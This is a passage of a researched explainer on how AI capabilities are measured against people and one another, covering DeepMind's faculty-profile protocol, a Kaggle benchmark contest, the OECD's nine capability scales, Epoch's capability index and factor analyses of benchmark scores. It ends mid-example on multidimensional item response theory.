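The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure has a clear cause, and the tasks should vary in format, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should test the limits of human ability. Testers should keep the tasks private, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

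Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States), because real work requires knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling. Leaving out adults with less education probably raises the human scores, so a system would look somewhat weaker than it would against all adults. Differences between countries on TIMSS suggest that the choice of country could matter as much.

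The last stage turns the scores into a profile. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 adults and an AI system take three attention tests, each marked out of 100:

| Test | People's average | Standard deviation | System's score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a rare signal in a long stream | 80 | 10 | 95 | +1.5 |
| Ignoring distracting text | 60 | 15 | 45 | −1.0 |
| Switching between two sources | 70 | 10 | 77 | +0.7 |

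The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The standardised score is the system's distance from the human average, in standard deviations:

standardised score = (system's score − people's average) / standard deviation

The system's three standardised scores average 0.4. The tester then calculates the same average for every person in the sample. If 690 of the 1,000 people come out below 0.4, the system is at the 69th percentile for attention. (That is roughly the number to expect if scores follow a bell curve and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5.)

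This result hides a weakness, because the system did worse than about 84% of people at ignoring distracting text. The result also depends on how the tester combines the tests. Averaging the raw scores would put the same system at about the 60th percentile, because the distraction test, on which people's scores vary most, would then have more influence. Burnell and colleagues do not prescribe a method. They call simple aggregation the easiest choice and suggest that item response theory could give more robust results.

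A percentile is easy to interpret and, unlike a populational measure, doesn't change when new AI models appear. But it can't go above 100, so it can't show further progress once a system outperforms everyone in the sample.

### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together, because someone who does worse than the system at memory may do better at social cognition. Suppose a system is exactly at the median on every faculty, and people's scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between any two faculties. Only about one person in 11 would then score below the system on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be (1/2)^10, or about one person in 1,000.

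If a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, only 1% of people beat it on any given one. Even if a different 1% beat it on each faculty, they would make up only 10% of the sample, so at least 90% of people would not beat it on any faculty. Burnell and colleagues therefore have a stronger case when they describe this system as able to match almost anyone in the sample.

A system that matches almost anyone in the sample still falls short of matching experts. With 1,000 adults, the 99th percentile depends on the ten best scores for each faculty, and the sample might include no professional mathematicians or diplomats. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. A stricter test would require the system to reach the highest human score on each faculty, but they point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to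 estimate.

The paper illustrates these cases with three charts. The systems and human scores in them are hypothetical, so the charts don't show how any real model compares with people.

### Uncertainty, and what counts as the system

For real profiles, Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty of every result. They name three main sources:

- **Task quality.** Poor prompts or too narrow a range of tasks can make the results much less informative.
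- **Construct validity.** A test meant for attention may partly measure something else, such as reading, or contamination may inflate the scores.
- **Stochasticity.** AI systems produce their output partly at random, so repeating a task can give a very different result, especially when the task has many steps.

The human sample also adds some uncertainty. A result at the 69th percentile has a margin of error of about three points either way with a sample of 1,000 people, and about nine points with 100.

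Companies usually release a model with instructions, tools and other software, which engineers call a harness, so testers also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest, because companies don't disclose how their systems work. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use.

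Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes the intelligence testers attribute to a model depend on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. They say the people being compared with the system should at least have the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures search instead of memory.

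### The Kaggle contest

Researchers need better tests before they can produce such profiles. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other faculties are public. DeepMind therefore ran a contest with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) invited entries for those four faculties and for executive functions between 17 March and 16 April 2026. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

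Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. One of its two makers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The benchmark has two sets of simple turn-based games, with four versions of each and 100 scenarios per version. In the Farm Games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources directly and spending several turns on a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to change strategy. In the Battle Games, the player has a team of three creatures and must discover which are effective against which opponents. In some versions, these relationships reverse during the game.

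The program ends a game early and scores it as a loss once the model can no longer win. In the Farm Games, it also awards a win as soon as the model switches correctly after the goal changes, because models that did so almost always went on to win. These shortcuts saved a lot of computation, since a game could last more than 20 turns with paragraphs of reasoning in each. But they also mean that the Farm Games test whether a model can change its plan more than whether it can stick to the new one, even though sticking to a plan is also an executive function.

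The maker gives examples of failures instead of a table of scores. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. In another, Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, found the best match for its opponent on the third turn but spent about ten more turns checking alternatives it already knew were worse. Soon after it committed to a choice, the relationships reversed, and it failed to explore again. The maker attributes this to poor working memory and a lack of flexibility. That is plausible, but one lost game isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

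Five people tried the games and found them quite trivial. This suggests that the rules weren't the obstacle for the models, but five testers are far too few for a percentile, because it could move only in steps of 20 points. Turn Bench's maker doubts that success in the games would carry over to practical work, and acknowledges that the benchmark hasn't shown stable results across prompts.

The same pair also entered the metacognition track. For that faculty, the maker suggests inferring a model's confidence from bets instead of asking for it. For example, a right answer might earn one point, a wrong answer lose three, and declining to answer earn nothing. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering gains p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that answers is therefore acting as if it were at least 75% confident, provided it is maximizing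 its expected score. This tests whether the model's assessment of its own limits affects its behavior, which a stated confidence would not show.

Another entry in the executive functions track has published scores, though its maker doesn't report winning a prize. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks models to assign employees to shifts. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 assignment slots. Google's OR-Tools software calculates the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 by comparison with it. Across all the models tested, the average fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The four highest overall scores were:

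| Model | Average | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average of the four but the second-highest score on large problems, so the best choice of model depends on the size of the schedule. The maker argues that the benchmark isolates planning from general reasoning. But filling a schedule with 3,360 slots is also a lot of work, and under ADeLe much of the added difficulty would count as volume. A fair human baseline would also be hard to set. Few people could fill so many slots by hand, but a person or AI system allowed to run OR-Tools could get the best schedule from the software.

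*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, a nocode.tech opinion piece, reports complaints that one of the contest's grand prizes went to "blatant AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. The complaints are thin evidence about the contest as a whole. But a prize doesn't show that a test measures what it should, and even a good entry would need the human sample and independent audit that Burnell and colleagues call for.

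### The OECD's nine scales

In June 2025, without waiting for new tests, the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. A tenth scale, for consciousness, exists in draft, but the OECD left it out of the release.

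Each scale has five levels, ordered by how hard the tasks are for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages. Level 5 requires AI to reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts look for the highest level at which AI performs reliably. They use formal tests where these exist, along with competitions and studies of particular systems, and rely on their own judgement for the rest. Language and vision have been benchmarked for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests.

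The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* are for November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Leading systems | Limits that the experts noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, social robots | Language models have no body and limited social perception; robots solve only basic problems |
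| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules | Excellent, but only in narrow fields |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program | Only somewhat novel, occasionally surprising |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No gradual learning from contact with the world |
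| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Need highly controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

No single system has this profile. The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero's strategies for board games, but AlphaZero can't hold a conversation. Language models were typically at level 2 for creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts them at only level 1 for problem solving. The table describes the whole field in late 2024, whereas DeepMind's protocol would profile one system. Someone choosing between two chatbots can't use the table, and anyone who reads it as a description of ChatGPT will overestimate ChatGPT on some scales.

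All nine ratings are at level 2 or 3, which the OECD says is partly because it placed past achievements at the lower levels and remaining problems at levels 4 and 5. The ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that AI is about halfway to human ability in everything. The levels also don't match across scales. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD's experts also expected AI to stop inventing facts only at level 5 for knowledge, but they put the critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help prevent this, at level 3 for metacognition.

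It is also unclear how much of a level AI has to master. According to the overview, a system must reliably have most of the capabilities described at a level to be rated there, but according to the chapter on method, AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level. The difference affects the language rating. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 and chose 3 because the models met most of its requirements. Under the stricter rule, the rating would have been 2.

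### Expert judgement and its use in policy

The OECD's experts consulted benchmarks and competitions where they could, so the ADeLe Team's objection that the OECD's levels are not based on test results is too strong if taken literally. But the chapter on method gives no score at which AI moves from one level to the next, and no figure for how closely the experts agreed. Another panel could rate the same evidence differently, and an outsider would have no calculation to check. ADeLe's demand levels also depend on judgement, but the team can test its ability estimates against a model's later results.

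The OECD is writing for different readers, such as an education ministry that may want to know whether AI can manage a classroom. A high score on MMLU-Pro won't tell the ministry that. A short description of what AI can and can't yet do is easier to use, even if it is less exact. The OECD's scales also cover robots and physical work, which ADeLe's written questions leave out. Expert judgement is a reasonable way to survey many kinds of technology, some of which have no good tests, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has improved by a particular amount or is better at one ability than another.

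The OECD has since applied the scales to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the abilities that each occupation requires with those of current AI on all nine scales. A smaller gap means more exposure to AI. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The gap for food preparation and serving is small even though AI is only at level 2 for manipulation, probably because these jobs require fairly low levels on many of the scales. The total can therefore be small even if robots still can't do the physical work. The OECD warns that the measure doesn't predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how employers organise work.

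Such comparisons become outdated unless the OECD updates its ratings. It planned to do so in early 2026 and to include reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, for the first time. In June 2026, the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured the new exposure measure but no revised ratings. The OECD also plans to survey experts monthly and, from 2027, to work on new tests for levels that existing benchmarks don't cover.

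## Epoch's capability index and the search for separate factors

The DeepMind, OECD and AGI score frameworks each start with a list of abilities and then assess models against it. Other researchers start with models' benchmark scores and infer abilities from which scores rise and fall together. They have found few separate abilities, and Epoch AI summarises most of what benchmarks share in a single number for each model.

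### One factor or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. Ryan Burnell, later the first author of the paper on DeepMind's framework, and his colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests for language models. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Using factor analysis, the team found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (explaining 33% of the variance in the models' scores), language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

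The best evidence for separate factors came from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

However, the three factors fitted the data poorly. They scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis produced much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models. In the published scores, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for almost four fifths of the variance in reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates two closely related models from the other 27.

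A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor. The researchers started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 because many were near copies of one another. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Ilić had reported a single general factor in the first version of this work, in 2023. The later version, with Gignac, uses scores from March 2024.

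The four abilities did not appear as separate factors. A statistical model that assumed them gave impossible results, including negative variances. A model with one general factor and one weaker factor, which combined knowledge with reading, fitted acceptably. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, while in people it is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

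Part of this difference is due to the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Yet the average correlation was 0.63 even among the six tests with 52 items or fewer. The narrow choice of tests is a more serious problem. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none measured spatial ability, memory or speed. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, so models that handle this format well would do better on all nine.

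Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence. It could instead be achievement, as when a student does well in every exam after studying all the past papers. Correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model with more training would do better on all the tests in either case.

Haznitrama and colleagues later ran a similar analysis on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and again found one factor.

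| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Comprehension, language modelling, reasoning | 82% in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, one weaker factor | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One general factor | 75% |

These results conflict less than they seem. Burnell's three factors correlated with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so a general factor could underlie them, as g underlies the broad abilities in human intelligence. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of next-word prediction, so they could not have found a language modelling factor. The percentages aren't comparable because each is a share of the variance in a different set of tests.

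A general factor could also reflect little more than model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so size alone leaves most of the factor's variance unexplained. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from capability, and it accounted for benchmark scores more simply than ordinary factor models.

### How the Epoch index works

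The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single ability from the start. Ho and colleagues take the curve from item response theory and use it for a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. If the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

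The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and scored 88%. A third model, released between them, took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2) |
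|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 12% (predicted) |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| New | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 88% |

The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. The middle model scored 88% on the same test, so its capability is 2. It scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. The new model scored 88% on the hard test, so its capability is 4. The formula then gives the two missing scores.

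The real calculation also estimates the slopes. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to link the benchmarks. A program then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones.

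Ho and colleagues also had to choose the scale's zero and unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its public index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. A score of 100 doesn't represent an average person or model, even though the numbers look like IQ scores.

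A model's scores can differ widely between benchmarks, even though it has a single capability index. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini an index of about 142. The model scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school competition, but 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder mathematics problems. GPT-5 nano, only three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath. A small difference in capability can therefore more than double a score where scores rise steeply with capability.

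### The case for one number

A single index is useful because most benchmarks can distinguish models only within a narrow range of capability. Early models all score close to zero on FrontierMath, and nearly all recent ones solve WinoGrande, so neither test can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025. Ho and colleagues linked dozens of tests to follow the leading models over several years. They estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

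Benchmarks also agree well enough to make a single summary score reasonable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If mathematics and coding tests measured mostly separate abilities, that gap should be larger.

Some of this agreement is due to the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period. Choosing among this month's models is harder because they may be close in general capability and differ mainly in their strengths.

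The index can also predict METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, which aren't part of its own data. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. An average of many tests thus predicted time horizons better than most single tests did, even though METR's tasks are mainly in software and many of the benchmarks aren't.

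The general trend also doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues removed random groups of benchmarks and repeated the calculation 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence for the speed of the whole field, but weaker evidence about individual models, because their strengths and weaknesses largely average out in a trend.

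The meaning of one unit is less clear. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, a critical essay, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing between models depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, and these fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. The two curves could rank models in the same order but give different gaps between them, especially for models near the top or bottom of a benchmark.

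### Claudiness

A single capability score can't show that a model is better at some tasks than at others of equal difficulty. These differences appear as gaps between the model's actual benchmark scores and the scores predicted from its overall capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

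In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a general dimension doesn't explain. Burnham used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, so a higher score on any benchmark raised it, and Burnham interpreted it as general capability.

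The second component had positive weights for tests in which models operate computers or do office work, and negative weights for tests of video, simple physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this as the pattern of Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, from 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

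The evidence for this second component is weak. When Burnham compared it with components from random data of the same shape, it was only borderline significant. Many scores were also missing, and Burnham filled them in with estimates from the five most similar models. This makes similar models look more alike than they may be, and could strengthen or weaken the pattern. The Claude pattern is still plausible because it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and the differences between predicted and actual scores on SWE-bench and GeoBench also support it.

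Burnham was more interested in why one dimension explains so much. In what he calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and benchmarks rise together only because companies work on all of them. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

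The distinction matters most for new kinds of task. In a deep world, a high index is a good reason to expect success on work that no company has trained its models to do, while in a contingent one it mainly shows that the developer has trained its models on many kinds of task. Burnham suggests testing an unusual skill that models haven't trained on and checking whether the results follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell which skills are unusual for a model.

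Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which together come closer to a profile. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that most generations of Claude were above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If Anthropic narrowed that gap by working on mathematics, "Claudiness" describes a company's priorities at one time more than a lasting division between abilities.

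### Four axes for models and people

The single scale does not work when it includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on simple visual puzzles. Three volunteers averaged 99.9% on VPCT, a test of predicting where a ball will roll, and graduates in science and technical subjects scored 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But on the expert questions in GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from outside the field scored only 22%, slightly below what guessing would give, while the best models score about 95%. Many models have scored high on the expert questions and low on the puzzles.

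No single scale can reproduce both results. On the index, every benchmark's curve rises with capability, so whoever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. The formula wrongly predicts that the person will win on GPQA if the person is rated above the model, or that the model will win on the puzzles if the model is rated higher.

A 2026 extension of the index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which show how much each ability counts towards its score, as well as a difficulty and a floor for guessing:

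expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × S(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)

S is the same S-shaped curve as before. Suppose an invented person has an ability of 3 for puzzles and 0 for science, and an invented model has 0 for puzzles and 4 for science. A puzzle test depends only on puzzle ability, has a difficulty of 1 and allows no guessing. A science exam depends only on science ability, has a difficulty of 2 and offers four options per question, so guessing sets a floor of 25%. The formula predicts 88% for the person and 27% for the model on the puzzle test, and 34% for the person and 91% for the model on the exam. The person does better on one test and the model on the other, which was impossible on one scale.

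The weighted sum makes the abilities compensatory, meaning that a high level on one can make up for a low level on another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the program did not converge on a solution.

Their Bayesian method starts with assumptions about which values are plausible for each ability, then uses the scores to narrow them down. It produces a range of values for each ability instead of the single best value that ordinary fitting finds, so readers can see how uncertain each estimate is.

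In this case, the assumptions matter a great deal, because the table of scores is only 6% full and the average test-taker has about six results. With no assumptions beyond the basic formula, repeated runs disagreed about what the four abilities were. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also told the program to expect each new release in a family of models to improve on the last, though the data could overrule this. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes:

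| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
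| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA | Unknown, because recent models haven't taken these tests |

The researchers named each axis by looking at the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. They caution that the science result mainly reflects breadth of recall. In chemistry, for example, human experts score only 43% on the hazardous-knowledge questions, because the questions cover more of the field than one person is likely to know.

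Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one. But that comparison included people and tests that are easy for people, where a single axis was bound to fail. The result shows that one axis is inadequate for people and models together, but it is much weaker evidence that models alone need four.

The uncertainties are large, particularly for people. All ten runs agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently from the other six. Those four put people an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities, a large gap given that the forecasts mostly excluded models whose ability was uncertain by more than 0.33 units. They also put the leading models still below the average person on fluid intelligence, while the other six put them above.

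This disagreement carries over into the forecasts. On the majority's figures, models will match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027. The 95% ranges for such dates extend as late as 2035, and some of the minority's are far wider. The data also stop before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Human performance may be even more uncertain than the wide ranges suggest. The human data include no expert scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles or VPCT, so the estimate of experts' fluid intelligence must come largely from the assumption that they are at least as good as skilled generalists. Some other human scores each come from one person. For example, on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the score for skilled generalists is that of a doctoral student in computer science, and the score for experts is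 that of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Better human data would narrow the forecasts more than a more elaborate model would.

### Shared variance and uneven abilities

The ADeLe Team objects to inferring abilities from differences among models. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains none of the differences between them, and factor analysis won't find it. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories on the AGI score, so a factor analysis of models like these could not identify memory storage as a dimension, though it may be their most serious weakness.

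This objection is sound, but the team takes it a step too far. It calls it inconsistent to believe that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and also that their abilities are jagged. The two beliefs are compatible, as these invented scores show:

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 75% | 25% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% |
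| Average person | 50% | 90% |

Among the three models, the two scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is better than the average person at mathematics and much worse at spatial puzzles. Factor analysis subtracts the models' average on each test from their scores, which removes any weakness they all share. Adding 50 points to every model's puzzle score would remove most of the unevenness without changing the factor.

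The Epoch index handles a shared weakness similarly. If all models do badly on spatial puzzles, the program assigns the puzzle benchmark a high difficulty without lowering any model's capability estimate. It cannot distinguish a test that is hard in general from one that is hard only for language models, because that requires a reference point outside the models being compared, such as human scores or ADeLe's demand levels.

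The separate indices for mathematics and software engineering have the same limit, because they also compare models with other models. A mathematics index five points above the general one means that the model is unusually good at mathematics for a language model, not that it is better at mathematics than at software engineering in absolute terms. This is often enough for choosing between two models, but someone deciding whether to use a language model at all needs to know the weaknesses that models share.

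### Scales that move

Because the index is a populational measure, a model's value can change without any new result for that model. In the example of the old, middle and new models, suppose the middle model had seen some of the easy test's questions in training and scored 95% instead of 88%. Its capability would rise from 2 to about 2.9. Since it still scores 50% on the hard test, that test's difficulty would rise by the same amount. The new model's capability would then rise from 4 to about 4.9, even though its own scores had not changed.

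In practice, many models have scores on both benchmarks in any popular pair, so one odd score has much less effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly as it adds data. Ho and colleagues found that changing the benchmark used to fix the scale, or the minimum number of results per model, made little difference. The ADeLe Team is right that the scale is unstable in principle, but these checks suggest that it has moved little so far.

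The choice of benchmarks is a more lasting problem. According to Epoch AI, the index combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, and a different collection would favour different models. More tests of computer use, for example, would probably have raised the scores of the 2025 Claude models. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even though the questions would be the same. They see this as a reason to work with single questions in future. ADeLe's fixed scale removes only part of the problem, because its levels don't depend on other models but a model's ability scores can still change with the set of questions.

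The ADeLe Team objects that time horizons explain and predict too little because they have only one dimension, and the same objection applies to the index. The objection is strong when the aim is to predict whether a model will solve a particular item, because a benchmark's average hides how much its items differ in their demands. However, the team doesn't test its method against the index on the same data, and the two have different uses. The index can place any model with results on at least four benchmarks, even one that is no longer available to test, whereas an ADeLe profile requires running the model on thousands of rated items.

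Anthropic ran into several of these limits when it applied the index to its own models. Anthropic (2026) included an internal version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks. A day after publication, it reworded the section to distinguish its version from Epoch's public one. According to a summary of the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public data, so the values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

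Most of those benchmarks were also below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's index value less certain. On a curve with a slope of 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and a model five units above it should score 99.3%. Those scores differ by only about one percentage point, so a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could hide the one-unit gap between the models. ADeLe has the same problem with strong models when it runs out of hard items.

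Anthropic used the index to check whether its progress had sped up. It split the trend at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio above 1 means faster progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, takes the results as a possible sign of a lasting acceleration. But the later slope depends heavily on the newest model, whose value is the least certain. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

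## BenchMIRT and abilities inferred from single questions

Epoch's index starts from one score per benchmark, so it can't show whether the questions inside a benchmark depend on different abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, infers abilities from the answers to single questions. It uses only the record of which models got which questions right, while ADeLe uses raters who read each question. From that record, Ai2 concluded that BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, mostly separates models by how well they reason.

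### One question and two abilities

BenchMIRT relies on multidimensional item response theory, which extends the basic response curve from one ability to several. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, gives the example of a mathematics test that mixes fluent calculation with conceptual reasoning. Each model gets a list of abilities, one per dimension, and each question gets a difficulty and a discrimination on every dimension. The discrimination sets how strongly that ability affects the chance of success. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, use a common version of the equation, which for two dimensions is:

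P(success) = S(a₁ × (ability₁ − difficulty₁) + a₂ × (ability₂ − difficulty₂))

S is the usual S-shaped curve, and a₁ and a₂ are the discriminations.

Suppose a question from a bias test has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1 on reasoning, and a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0 on safety. Model A has a reasoning ability of 2 and a safety ability of 0, while model B has a reasoning ability of 0 and a safety ability of 2.

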